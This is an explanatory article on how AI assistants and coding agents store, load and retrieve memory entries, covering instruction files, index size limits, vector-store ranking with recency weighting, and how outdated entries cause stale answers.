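# How AI assistants load stored memory at the start of a conversation, and how long entries last

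## What an assistant's memory is and what happens when a conversation starts

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that produce text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Many assistants also have a feature called memory. For example, a user mentions in March that she runs a bakery, and in a new conversation in May, the assistant drafts an advertisement without asking what she sells. It can do this because an application saved a note about the bakery and placed it in the model's input before her May message. The model itself didn't learn anything about her between the two conversations. Products differ in how they create notes, how they supply them to the model and how long they keep them, but nearly all use this basic arrangement. Nearly all also share its main weakness, which is that a note may be out of date, as it would be if the bakery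 had closed in April.

### Weights, context window and memory store

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they hold whatever the model can state without being told. They stay fixed after training, and chatting with the model does not change them. *AI Meets Brain* (2025), a survey of memory in brains and AI agents, calls knowledge stored in the weights parametric memory and notes that a model with frozen weights has no information about anything later than its training cutoff. A company may train a later model on old chats, and OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) allows for this unless the user switches it off, but that process is too slow and general to keep track of one person's plans.

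A model must get any information its weights lack from its context window, the text it can read at once. Anthropic, which makes Claude, says in its *Context windows* documentation that everything in a request counts towards the window, including the instructions, the messages, any attached documents and the answer the model is writing. Developers measure the window in tokens, which can be whole words or parts of words. OpenAI estimates that a token is about four characters of English, or three-quarters of a word. As of November 2026, the newest Claude models take up to a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, and several older ones take 200,000 tokens.

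The model retains nothing between messages, even within a single conversation. The application resends the whole transcript at every turn, as Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* explains, and the model reads it again from the start. A new conversation therefore starts with an empty transcript, but the context window is rarely empty because the application puts its own text before the user's first message. This text includes the system prompt, in which the developer sets out the assistant's role and rules. Stored memory can go in the system prompt or next to it.

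A memory entry is one stored note, such as a fact, a preference or an instruction. The memory store is the place outside the model where the application keeps its entries: a folder of text files, an ordinary database, or a vector store, which finds texts by similarity of meaning. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, describes the whole as a loop of writing, managing and reading. Slightly simplified, it comes to two lines:

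*reply = model(message, read(store, message), goals)*

*new store = update(store, message, reply, feedback)*

Only the store changes from one round to the next. The model stays the same, so if the assistant treats the baker differently in May, the difference comes from her message, from chance, or from what the read step returned. Du stresses that a good update step summarises, merges duplicates, resolves contradictions and deletes, as well as adding lines. The two lines also affect each other, since replies influence what the application writes to the store and those entries influence later replies, so one bad entry can do damage for a long time.

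Du gives three reasons why most deployed agents avoid storing facts about a user in the model's weights. It is hard to find where a fact such as a birthday is stored, techniques for removing a fact are immature, and each new fact requires more training. Fang, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Route to Remember*. They trained a small add-on to the model Qwen3.5-9B for each of eight users, so that it could answer questions about that user with no notes in the context window. It answered 59.9% of 1,438 questions correctly, compared with 47.8% for a system that retrieved notes and 51.9% for one that put all the extracted notes into the context. However, the add-on lost older facts as new ones were added, and it had trouble recognizing when a fact had never been recorded, in which case it tended to invent one. The accuracy is promising, but Fang and colleagues describe the memory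 of current production agents as almost exclusively text.

### The life of one entry

Suppose a traveller writes to an assistant, "I'm in Singapore this week. Where should I eat tonight?" The assistant recommends a restaurant and saves the entry "The user is in Singapore this week."

With ChatGPT's saved memories, the model adds, changes or deletes entries through a tool called "bio", a function that the application lets it call. Users seldom ask it to do this. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,050 entries from chat histories donated by ChatGPT users and found that only 4% followed an explicit request. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) similarly found that 95.36% of 7,051 entries, belonging to 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, were created without a command. Both teams searched the user's preceding message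 for words such as "remember", so they would have missed oddly phrased requests, but the margin is too wide for that to matter much.

Arguably the assistant should never have noted a one-week trip. OpenAI's policy, as Dash and colleagues describe it, excludes short-lived facts, and the entries they studied do tend to record lasting ones. Among the entries that recorded a state of mind, 73% contained a wish or goal and only 14% an emotion. But Zaman and Hoque give examples of temporary complaints that were stored as lasting descriptions, including an entry that the user "experiences a persistent dry cough". It is harder to judge from examples how often this happens. An entry can also be doubtful from the start. Dash and colleagues found one stating that a user likes Nirvana, which ChatGPT had derived from a request for bands like Nirvana. When they had the model GPT-4o rate each entry against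 the user's full history, it rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, and the remaining 9% as weakly supported or unsupported.

The entry is now stored separately from the conversation that produced it. Deleting the chat in ChatGPT leaves the entry in place. The same is true in the version of Claude's memory that Anthropic introduced in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. If the entry has no date, deleting the conversation, which did have one, removes the only evidence of which week "this week" was.

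The next evening the traveller opens a new chat and asks for takeaway that is still open. The application joins the system prompt, the stored entry and the message, in that order, into a single text. The model receives this text and uses the stored entry to suggest places in Singapore. Anthropic explains the same sequence with the example of a preference that a user states on a Tuesday and the application inserts before the first message of a new conversation on Thursday.

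After the traveller flies home, the entry stays in memory unless something replaces it. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the company's 2026 announcement of a redesigned memory, illustrates both outcomes with a trip to Singapore. With the old entry still in place, a user asks for takeaway and gets an answer that opens with the local time in Singapore, about 5:19 on a Sunday morning, and lists all-night restaurants there. With the entry updated, the assistant starts from the user's home area in California and lists places open that Saturday evening. OpenAI chose these examples to advertise its redesign, in which a background process rewrites the memory after the trip, but the old entry and the question are enough to produce the stale answer.

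The user can also replace the entry by editing it, or the model can replace it during a chat when the user mentions being back. If nobody changes the entry, how long it lasts depends on the product's default. ChatGPT's saved memories stay until the user deletes them, according to OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*. Anthropic documented in November 2026 that the notes its coding agent, Claude Code, keeps for itself stay until the user or the model edits or deletes them. Other systems delete entries automatically after a set period, called a time-to-live.

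### Three times at which memory can arrive

The Singapore entry was already in the context window when the traveller's second conversation started, but it could have been loaded later or not at all.

Loading everything at the start is the simplest method. Claude Code does this with CLAUDE.md, a text file in which developers write standing instructions for a project. At launch, the whole file enters the context window in a message directly after the system prompt. The model doesn't have to look entries up, so it can't miss one by failing to search for it. However, every entry takes up room in every conversation, relevant or not, and Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall fall as the window fills, an effect called context rot. Outdated entries are also loaded every time, and can affect conversations where no one would think to check for their influence.

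An application can instead load an index at the start and leave the details for later. Claude Code does this with its own notes. It begins each session with the opening part of MEMORY.md, which lists the notes, and opens the separate topic files only when it needs them. This makes far more material available for the same number of tokens, provided that each file's one-line description is good enough for the model to recognise when the file matters. If the description says only "travel", the model may not open the Singapore note.

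With on-demand retrieval, an assistant need not load any memory at the start of a conversation. It searches when a message calls for it. If a user asks Claude what they discussed about a topic last month, Claude searches the old chats, and the search appears on screen as a tool call. A stale entry does no harm until a search retrieves it. But a request for takeaway doesn't mention travel, so it may not trigger a search, and a model that doesn't search will miss a useful entry as easily as a harmful one.

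For a short time in 2025, Claude and ChatGPT handled memory in opposite ways. Claude began each conversation with a blank slate and searched past chats only when asked, while ChatGPT included details of earlier conversations at the start of every new one. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison described this difference in *Claude Memory* (2025), drawing on reverse-engineering work by Shlok Khemani. Willison preferred Claude's visible searches. He often opens a new chat to get rid of a conversation that has gone wrong, and he had worried that automatic loading would carry the bad material over. Khemani's notes partly reassured him, because ChatGPT passed on only the user's side of recent chats. Willison updated the post the same day, after Anthropic announced a memory summary for business customers that looked much more like OpenAI's design.

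Most products now mix the methods. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* recommended a hybrid for some settings, loading some data up front for speed and fetching the rest as the agent works, which it acknowledged is slower than loading data in advance. In the Claude app of 2026, topics saved in earlier chats carry over into new ones, and the app also offers search of old chats. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* (autumn 2026), ChatGPT can draw on saved memories, past chats, files and connected apps, but it does not search the history for every response. Saying that "the assistant has a memory of this" is therefore too vague to explain an odd answer, because the entry may have been in the context window from the start or a search may have just fetched it.

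### From saved notes to memory files

Researchers had memory systems working before the large products did. Du's survey highlights Generative Agents, a 2023 experiment in which 25 simulated townspeople each had a timestamped record of observations and retrieved entries by recency, relevance and importance.

OpenAI began testing memory in ChatGPT with a small group of users on 13 February 2024. It dates the launch of saved memories to April of that year, and by 5 September the feature had reached free users as well as Plus, Team and Enterprise customers. These memories were a list of separate notes, written during conversations. On 10 April 2025, ChatGPT became able to refer to all past chats as well as the list, at first only for paying users. Free users began getting a lighter version on 3 June. The 2026 redesign moved most of the work of maintaining memory into a background process that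 keeps a broader summary current.

Coding agents instead store memory in plain files. In September 2025 Anthropic described agents that write notes to a file and read them back after their context has been cleared, and released a file-based memory tool in beta for developers. By November 2026 the Claude Code documentation listed comparable instruction files, namely AGENTS.md, which several coding tools share, and the rules files of Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Windsurf. People write most of these files by hand, and they contain mainly instructions rather than recollections. Claude Code also has a separate folder for notes that the model writes automatically from a user's corrections and preferences.

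The Claude app has also moved towards files. Anthropic extended memory to all users, free and paid, in March 2026, as Glennon reported for Syracuse University in *Claude Has a Memory. Here’s How to Use It*. At that time, memory was a summary rebuilt every 24 hours. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* later announced the summary's replacement with short topic files that the model updates during the chat, so a deadline moved to September in one conversation is already correct in the next. If a user corrects an old company name in a file, the correction carries into every later conversation, as would a mistake.

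### Fixed wording, changing facts

A stored sentence can become outdated because its wording stays the same when the facts change. A model that reads "The user is in Singapore this week" cannot check where the user is, so it answers as if the user were still there. Expressions like "this week", "currently" and "next Saturday" add to the problem because their meaning depends on when they are read. OpenAI gives the example of a birthday party planned for "next Saturday". A week later, the words still refer to a party in the future.

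The model also does not treat an entry differently from other text just because it is old. Anthropic says that in Claude Code, the model treats both instruction files and notes as context and is not guaranteed to follow them. Nothing in this arrangement separates true entries from expired ones. Du gives the example of a personal assistant that sends a birthday card to a user's former partner at an old address. Without an explicit mechanism, the assistant cannot tell the 2024 address from the 2022 one.

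Claude Code now records when a note was written if the note begins with a standard header. A date makes the Singapore entry nearly harmless, because any reader can work out that the week is over. But a date alone does not show whether an entry such as "The user lives in Leeds", saved two years ago, is still true. The user may have moved the following month.

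## Loading memory from files

An outdated entry can do harm only if it reaches the model. When memory is stored as a folder of text files, fixed rules determine which files the application loads at the start of a conversation, in what order, and how much of each. Anyone can read the files, but the rules are recorded elsewhere, and some of them cause the application to leave out text without notifying the user.

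### What Claude Code reads at launch

Claude Code starts from the working directory, the folder in which the developer launches it. Suppose this is `shop/api`, inside a project called `shop`. According to Anthropic's documentation of November 2026, the program puts instruction files into the context window in this order:

1. a CLAUDE.md that her company has installed on the machine for all users (on Linux, at `/etc/claude-code/CLAUDE.md`)
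2. her own `~/.claude/CLAUDE.md`, which applies to all her projects
3. `shop/CLAUDE.md`, then `shop/CLAUDE.local.md` if she keeps private notes there
4. `shop/api/CLAUDE.md`, then `shop/api/CLAUDE.local.md`

Claude Code also looks in every folder above the working folder, so it loads even a forgotten CLAUDE.md higher up the disk. It joins all the files it finds, from the most general to the most specific, and no file overrides another. This differs from ordinary configuration, where a project's setting usually replaces the user's. If the user's file says to use tabs and the project's file says to use spaces, the model receives both instructions, and Anthropic warns that the model may pick one arbitrarily.

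Some files load only when needed. Claude Code loads `shop/api/payments/CLAUDE.md` when the model reads or edits another file in `payments`, and a project can also have rules that load only with files of a certain type. A CLAUDE.md can import other files by putting an @ sign before their names. Imports help to organise a long file but don't reduce token use, because Claude Code loads the imported text at launch as well. It strips HTML comments from what it loads at launch, so a maintainer can use them to note when and why the team added a rule without using more tokens.

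The joined text goes into a user message after the system prompt. Claude Code puts an introduction before it that includes the words "you MUST follow them exactly as written" (reproduced in Xu and Wu, 2026, *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*), but nothing enforces the instructions. For a step that must happen every time, such as running a check before each commit, Anthropic recommends a hook, a command that Claude Code runs at a fixed point regardless of what the model does.

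Many projects keep their instructions in AGENTS.md instead. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) found an AGENTS.md, a CLAUDE.md or both in 26.3% of 22,854 popular and active GitHub repositories checked in October 2026. Claude Code has read AGENTS.md since 18 September 2026, but by default only if it finds no CLAUDE.md or CLAUDE.local.md in the working directory or above it. The developer's personal file in `~/.claude` doesn't count. So a developer who creates a CLAUDE.local.md to record one private preference stops Claude Code from reading the team's AGENTS.md on her machine, and she gets no warning, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). She can avoid this by changing a setting so that Claude Code reads both files, or by importing AGENTS.md from a CLAUDE.md.

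### MEMORY.md and what it costs

Claude Code keeps a separate set of the model's own notes for each project. The notes come in four types: the user's role and preferences, corrections, ongoing work, and places to find outside information. Anthropic says the model skips anything it could work out from the code.

At the start of a conversation, Claude Code loads MEMORY.md, the index to these notes, up to 200 lines or 25KB, whichever comes first. It leaves out the rest of the index and doesn't load the topic files until the model opens them. If the model adds each new line at the bottom, the newest entries are the first to be left out when the index grows too long.

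Claude Code measures the file each time the model writes to it. If the file is near a limit, Claude Code reminds the model to shorten the index. If the file is over a limit, Claude Code still saves the text but returns an error with an instruction to rewrite the index. Anthropic describes this check only for the model's own writes, so a user who lengthens the file in a text editor may get no warning.

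At four characters a token, 25KB is a little over 6,000 tokens, or about 3% of a 200,000-token window and 0.6% of a million-token window. The memory takes up this space in every session in the project, even when no entry is relevant. The line limit often makes the real figure lower. For example, 200 lines of 80 characters are 16,000 characters, or 4,000 tokens.

Claude Code loads the whole CLAUDE.md file at launch unless it exceeds 4 MiB, in which case it loads none of it. Since 4 MiB is about a million tokens, the file's length is in practice up to whoever writes it. Anthropic advises fewer than 200 lines. In Zarzycki's census, the median repository had 818 words of instructions (about 1,100 tokens), and one in ten had more than 3,010 words (about 4,000 tokens).

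### A memory directory that the model opens itself

Anthropic's *Memory tool* documents a memory tool for developers who build their own assistants on Claude. The model calls the tool to request a file operation, and the developer's application carries it out and returns the result. The paths in these requests begin with `/memories`, but the developer chooses how to store the data, for example in a folder for each user or as rows in a database. The application must also reject any path that leads outside `/memories`.

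With this tool, no entry is in the context window when the conversation begins. Instead, the API adds an instruction to the system prompt, in capitals, to view the memory directory "BEFORE DOING ANYTHING ELSE". It also tells the model to assume that its context could be reset at any moment, so that it saves its progress as it works. The model has six commands:

| Command | What it does | When it returns an error |
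|---|---|---|
| `view` | Lists a directory, or shows a file with numbered lines | The path does not exist |
| `create` | Writes a new file | The file already exists, unless the developer chooses to allow overwriting |
| `str_replace` | Replaces a passage, or deletes it if the model supplies no new text | The old passage is missing or occurs more than once |
| `insert` | Adds text after a given line | The file has no such line |
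| `delete` | Removes a file, or a directory and everything in it | The path does not exist |
| `rename` | Renames or moves a file or directory | The source is missing, or the new name is taken |

In Anthropic's example, a user asks for help with a customer service ticket. The model first sends `view` with the path `/memories`, and the application returns the names and sizes of two files, `customer_service_guidelines.xml` and `refund_policies.xml`. The model sends a second `view` for the guidelines and gets back numbered lines, including an instruction to address customers by their first name. It then offers to draft a response based on the guidelines. The model makes both lookups before giving the user any help, and it never opens the refund policies. It has only the file names to judge by, so it can miss a useful file with a vague name, just as it can miss one with a vague index line.

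Edits are strict about wording. Suppose the file `/memories/travel.md` contains the line "The user is in Singapore this week." The user mentions being home again, and the model sends this command:

```
{
  "command": "str_replace",
  "path": "/memories/travel.md",
  "old_str": "The user is in Singapore for the week.",
  "new_str": "The user is back home in California."
}
```

The file contains "this week", not "for the week", so the application changes nothing and returns an error. The error begins "No replacement was performed" and includes the explanation that the old text "did not appear verbatim" in the file. Requiring an exact match keeps the model from altering the wrong passage. The model can recover by viewing the file and copying the line exactly. If it continues the conversation without doing so, the Singapore entry remains. If it uses `insert` to add the new sentence, the file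 will then list the user as being in both Singapore and California.

### Codex and OpenClaw

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, loads files in much the same way. As of May 2026, according to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, it reads one global file, then at most one file from each folder, going from the project's top folder down to the working directory. An AGENTS.override.md file replaces the AGENTS.md in the same folder, but Codex joins files from different folders. OpenAI says that files nearer the working directory override earlier ones because they come later in the prompt, though the earlier text stays in the prompt too.

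Codex stops adding memory files once they reach 32 KiB in total, about 8,000 tokens. It starts at the top of the project, so it leaves out the files closest to the directory it is working in, which are usually the most specific.

OpenClaw, an agent that people install themselves and can reach through apps such as Telegram, relies on files even more. Its *System prompt* documentation of May 2026 lists several files that OpenClaw supplies on every turn, including AGENTS.md, USER.md for the user's preferences, and MEMORY.md for lasting facts. The default limits are 12,000 characters per file and 60,000 in total, so a full set takes about 15,000 tokens, or 7.5% of a 200,000-token window. When OpenClaw shortens a file, it leaves the original intact, puts a marker at the cut, and can add a warning to the system prompt, so the model can tell that text is missing and has a reason to read the rest.

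OpenClaw also keeps a dated file of notes for each day. According to OpenClaw's *Memory overview*, which dates from after July 2026, today's and yesterday's notes load when the user starts afresh with `/new` or `/reset`, and the model has to search for older ones. This would suit the Singapore entry, which would stop loading automatically after two days unless the model or a background process had copied it into MEMORY.md.

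Hermes Agent, from Nous Research, assembles its context once, at the start of a session. According to Nous Research's *Which File Does What?*, if a user corrects an entry mid-session, the correction appears in the conversation but enters the system prompt only in the next session. Until then, the model's context contains both the old entry and the correction.

### Do instruction files help?

Several studies tested instruction files in 2026. The largest on whether they help agents finish tasks is *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026). It used 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark built from real problem reports in popular Python projects, and 138 new tasks from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written instruction files. It tested Codex (with GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.1 mini), Claude Code (Sonnet 4.5) and Qwen Code (Qwen3-30B-Coder). Each agent worked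 without a file, with an agent-generated file and, on the new tasks, with the developers' own file.

Generated files lowered the success rate by 0.5% on the first set and 2% on the second, while developers' files raised it by 2.4%. These differences could easily be due to chance, although developers' files did significantly better than generated ones. The effect on cost was clearer. Generated files raised it by 20% on one set and 23% on the other, and developers' files raised it by up to 19%. Gloaguen and colleagues attribute the increase to extra work, since agents with a file ran more tests and searched and read more files.

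The agents followed the files. They used the package manager uv 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. Most of the files also contained an overview of the project, but these overviews did not help agents find the relevant code any sooner.

Loading the file differently made no clear difference to success either. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, compared no file, the whole file in every prompt, and a set of pages that the agent could open on demand. Over 288 runs on 17 tasks, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 passed 53.3%, 55.6% and 55.6% of the time, respectively. Codex with GPT-5.5 passed 58.8%, 56.9% and 52.9%. The experiment was too small to settle much, because with 17 tasks it would have missed even a 30-point difference nearly half the time. For two of the three projects, the on-demand pages were also many times longer than the file,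 so the content varied as well as the delivery. The runs that failed only a few tests were more informative. Khatri found that the agents in those runs had made programming mistakes that no fact about the project would have prevented.

Results conflict on whether instruction files make assistants more efficient. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Lulla and others in which AGENTS.md files were associated with 28.6% less running time and 16.6% fewer tokens, whereas Gloaguen and colleagues found that costs rose. One of Khatri's projects suggests why both could be right. Its file warned that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full set 3.67 times per attempt without the file, 2.44 times with it, and 1.67 times with the on-demand page. A file can save time with a warning like that or add time with an instruction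 to test thoroughly, so an average over many projects is a poor guide to the effect of any one file.

### Do agents follow them?

Teams often write these files to get code in a particular style, but code can pass a task's tests without following that style. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) measured compliance with one easily checked rule: begin every new or changed function with the comment `// @tracked`. Over 1,650 Claude Code sessions, the comment never appeared when there was no file. With a file, Sonnet 4.6 included it in roughly 60% to 68% of functions on the main test project.

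McMillan varied the length of the file from 25 to 500 lines, the position of the rule, the number of files, and whether a second file contradicted the rule. None of these had a detectable effect on adherence. The result for length conflicts with Anthropic's advice that longer files reduce adherence, at least for a rule this simple and files of this length. The result for contradiction is also narrow, because the second file only banned comments of that kind in general, while the rule asked for a specific one.

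The task made more difference. Compliance was 71.3% when the agent built a new dashboard and 45.1% when it reworked an existing sidebar. Compliance also tended to fall during a session. The odds dropped by about 5.6% with each additional function, although the decline was uneven and McMillan noticed it only after collecting the data.

In real projects, agents' compliance varies sharply from one instruction to the next. Voria and colleagues turned written instructions into scripts and ran them on 6,541 commits, or saved changes, that agents had made in 268 repositories. Agents complied more often than not, but they tended to follow a given instruction either consistently or not at all, so an agent that obeys most of a team's rules may still ignore others.

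Xu and Wu tested what happens when the instruction file is out of date. They built 40 small Python projects in which the file specified one convention and all the existing code used another, such as `print` in the file and `logging` in the code. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol then added a feature to each project. The agents followed the stale file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. Codex rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those.

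Xu and Wu attribute this to the agent receiving the file as a user instruction and the code as tool output. Developers train models to give tool output lower priority so that hostile text in a web page can't take control. Xu and Wu then added one sentence to the user's personal instruction file, telling the agent to follow the code where it disagrees with the documentation and to report each disagreement. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, and Codex stopped rewriting working modules.

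That is a large effect for one sentence, but in all 40 projects it was the file that was outdated, not the code. If a team used its file to introduce a new convention before anyone had changed the old code, the sentence would have the opposite of the intended effect. The assistant also needs something to check the file against, such as code that shows a line about `print` is outdated. Nothing in a project folder would show that a note about where the user lives is out of date.

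### Choosing a layout

These results support using a short file that always loads and holds only what the model couldn't find out for itself, such as an unusual command or a slow test suite. Longer material can go in files that load on demand, if their names and descriptions are clear.

It is less clear who should write the entries. Gloaguen and colleagues found that developers' files performed better than generated ones, but the generated files mostly described the code. Notes that a model takes from a user's corrections contain information that the code does not, so the result may not apply to MEMORY.md. Hand-written files depend on someone remembering to update them. Xu and Wu cite a study of 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of AI configuration files never changed after the first version. Zarzycki found that 81.8% of instruction sets in popular projects had changed at least once,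 though an edited set can still contain outdated instructions.

Splitting instructions across several files instead of keeping one lets each team maintain its own rules, but the files may contradict each other, or different tools may read different ones. Of the 2,388 repositories in Zarzycki's census with both an AGENTS.md and a CLAUDE.md, most use one file to point to the other, but 598 keep separate content in each. In those repositories, Codex and Claude Code load different instructions by default.

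The main failures have symptoms that a user can recognise, and the tools offer ways to check:

| What the user notices | Likely cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant uses old notes but not recent ones | The index is too long and its end did not load | In Claude Code, the length of MEMORY.md against 200 lines and 25KB; in OpenClaw, the command `/context list` |
| A rule has no effect from the start | The file did not load, perhaps because a CLAUDE.local.md displaced AGENTS.md | In Claude Code, the list of memory files under `/context all` or `/memory` |
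| The assistant follows a rule in one session and its opposite in the next | Two loaded files disagree | In Codex, a request to list the instruction sources it loaded; then the files themselves |
| The assistant follows a rule at first and later drops it | The file loaded, but the model is not following it consistently | The changed code, with an automatic check or a hook |

Rewording may help with the last of these, since Anthropic says specific instructions work better than vague ones. But McMillan's rule was very specific, and Sonnet 4.6 still didn't follow it in about a third of functions.

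## Finding memories in a vector store

A memory file works well while it is short. Once a user has thousands of entries, the application can't load them all, and even an index with one line per entry would be too long. A vector store lets the application load only the few entries closest in meaning to the current message. It selects them by a similarity score, which doesn't measure whether an entry is still true.

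### From a chat message to a search result

Mem0, which makes memory software for AI applications, documents a procedure that most such systems use. Suppose a user writes, "I prefer aisle seats."

1. A language model reads the message and extracts a fact worth keeping, "User prefers aisle seats".
2. A smaller model turns that sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers standing for its meaning.
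3. The application stores the sentence and the embedding with metadata, such as the user's identifier, a category and the date.
4. When a new message arrives, the application embeds it in the same way. This is the query.
5. The database ranks the stored entries by how close their embeddings are to the query's.
6. The application takes the top *k* entries and puts their text in the prompt. The developer chooses *k*, which is 10 by default in Mem0.

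The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For a query *q* and a memory entry *m*, each a list of *n* numbers, it is

*cos(q, m) = (q₁m₁ + q₂m₂ + … + qₙmₙ) / (|q| × |m|)*

where |*q*| is the length of the list treated as an arrow, √(q₁² + q₂² + … + qₙ²). Two arrows pointing the same way score 1 and two at right angles score 0. With only two numbers each, (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Real embeddings are much longer. In a cost study of Mem0, *Beyond the Context Window* (2026), each fact had 1,536 numbers.

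A high score means that two texts are about similar things, but not necessarily that one answers the other. freeCodeCamp, a programming education site, gives the example of a user who once said "I live in Austin, Texas" and now asks for a flight to "my hometown". The search may well return the Austin entry, and the assistant may book a flight to Austin. But people often live away from their hometown, and the score would be the same whether or not this user does.

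Metadata lets the application narrow the search before ranking. Every search needs at least a filter for the user's identifier, because without one the closest match could be a fact about somebody else.

### Searching when the conversation has just opened

The query is normally the user's latest message, or the last few. The hosted service from Zep, another company that sells agent memory, uses the four most recent messages, according to Zep's *Retrieving context*. At the start of a conversation there is only one message, which may give the search plenty to match ("Find a dentist near home") or almost nothing ("Hi").

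Zep deals with this by adding a user summary, a short description generated from everything it has stored about the person. Zep includes the summary regardless of the message's content, if the developer has enabled summaries and one exists. *Fortunate Recall* (2026) listed the lack of special handling for the start of a session among the gaps in Zep's 2025 design, and the summary fills at least part of that gap. But an outdated line in the summary reaches every conversation, as it does with a file that always loads.

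Memory systems can also take time to process new messages. Zep can take a few minutes, so it tells developers to send the last four to six messages of the conversation along with the retrieved memory. This doesn't help a user who mentions a move, closes the chat and opens another a minute later. The new conversation doesn't contain the earlier messages, and the store may not contain the move yet.

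Zep also advises developers to place retrieved text just before the user's latest request, as ordinary input, rather than in the system prompt. Some of the text may have come from other people's documents, and putting it in the system prompt would give it more authority than it deserves.

### When the closest match is out of date

In a realistic example with invented figures, a user asks an assistant to "find a dentist near home". The store has an entry from 300 days ago, "The user's home is in Seattle, close to her dentist", and one from 10 days ago, "The user has moved to Portland". The Seattle entry scores 0.82 because it mentions both a home and a dentist, while the Portland entry mentions neither and scores 0.61. If the application takes only the top result, the assistant looks for dentists in Seattle.

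A common remedy is to multiply each score by a weight that shrinks with age. With a half-life of 180 days, the weight halves every 180 days:

*weighted score = similarity × 0.5^(age in days / 180)*

| Entry | Similarity | Age | Weight | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home in Seattle | 0.82 | 300 days | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Moved to Portland | 0.61 | 10 days | 0.96 | 0.59 |

The Portland entry now ranks well above the Seattle entry. It would have ranked below it if the Seattle entry had been less than about 87 days old, so the remedy works only when enough time passes between the old entry and the change.

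The same formula can also rank an important memory too low. Suppose the user asks for a recipe, and a 700-day-old note about her peanut allergy scores 0.80. The note's age gives it a weight of 0.07, which cuts the score to 0.05, below almost any recent remark about food. Age is a rough guide to whether an address is still correct, but a very poor guide to whether someone still has an allergy. Missing an allergy is also far more dangerous than using an old address.

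Adding recency to the score penalizes old entries less than multiplying by it. Redis, a database company, documents a formula that takes a weighted sum of similarity and recency, with separate half-lives for the time since an entry was created and the time since it was last used. If similarity counts for 70% and age since creation for 30%, with the same half-life of 180 days, Portland scores 0.72, Seattle 0.67 and the allergy note 0.58. But a brand-new entry with a similarity of only 0.40 also scores 0.58, so recent trivia can rank as high as serious facts. With weights of 80% and 20%, Seattle scores higher than Portland again.

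Mem0 has offered its own version, described in *Memory Decay*, since 4 May 2026, but it is off by default. It multiplies each score by a factor between 0.3 and 1.5, depending on how recently and how often searches have returned the entry. With the lower limit, the allergy note would keep a score of at least 0.24. Mem0 plans to let categories such as health carry more weight, but has not released this.

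Counting use instead of age creates a different problem, because every search that returns the Seattle entry also refreshes it. If searches about home keep returning both entries, both get similar boosts, and the Seattle entry ranks first again because its similarity is higher. Mem0's *Agent Memory Staleness* reports that the feature moved the correct entry to first place in three of four cases, but this was the vendor's own test and is far too small to show how often that happens.

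Ranking matters less when the application inserts ten entries, because both cities would probably be in the prompt. The model could then choose the correct one if each entry included its date.

### Mem0: from overwriting to adding

The simplest way to keep Seattle out of the results is to remove it when the user moves. Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025), in *Mem0*, described a system that left this to a model. After each exchange, GPT-4o mini received the new message and reply, the ten messages before them and a summary of the conversation, and extracted any lasting facts. For each fact, the system retrieved the ten most similar entries, and the model chose one of four operations:

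- add the fact as a new entry
- update an existing entry with the extra detail
- delete an entry that the fact contradicts
- do nothing, because the store already has the fact.

When the user mentioned Portland, the model could delete the Seattle entry, but only if the search found that entry and the model detected the contradiction. If the model deleted the wrong entry, the fact stored there was lost.

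Mem0 dropped this design in April 2026. According to Mem0's *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026), updates had sometimes erased key details and deletions had removed facts that users needed later. A single model call now extracts facts and adds them without changing existing entries, which takes about half as long. In the company's example, a user moves from New York to San Francisco and the store keeps both cities, so the assistant can tell what "your old neighborhood" refers to. An independent review of the open-source code, titled *Mem0* and last checked on 30 May 2026, found that the code also only adds entries, so the application has to make any corrections or deletions explicitly.

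The search therefore has to handle outdated entries. Mem0 now combines similarity with matches on keywords and on the names of people, places and things. On 13 May it added a feature it calls temporal reasoning to its hosted platform. Mem0 says this links entries about the same changing fact and gives the older one an end date when a new one replaces it. The older entry remains searchable but should rank lower when the question is about the present. In Mem0's own April tests, before this change, resolving contradictions was among its weakest categories.

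### Zep: facts with dates

Zep's design included end dates from the beginning. *Zep* (Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues, 2025) describes a knowledge graph, a network that links people, places and things, with each link representing a fact. For example, "The user lives in Seattle" is a link from the user to Seattle. The graph also stores the original messages, called episodes, and connects each fact to the episode it came from.

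Each fact can have four dates. Two give when it became true and when it stopped being true, and the other two give when the system recorded each change. If a user marries in March and the system processes the news in April, it can still answer that she got married in March. A model works out these dates from the time of the message, so it can convert "two weeks ago" to a calendar date. This avoids the problem that "this week" caused in the Singapore entry.

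When a new fact arrives, a model compares it with related facts already in the graph. If the new fact places the user in Portland and an older one places them in Seattle, the system sets the end date of the Seattle fact to the start date of the Portland one and keeps both. Later searches combine similarity, keywords and links from the nodes already found, and the model receives each fact with its dates.

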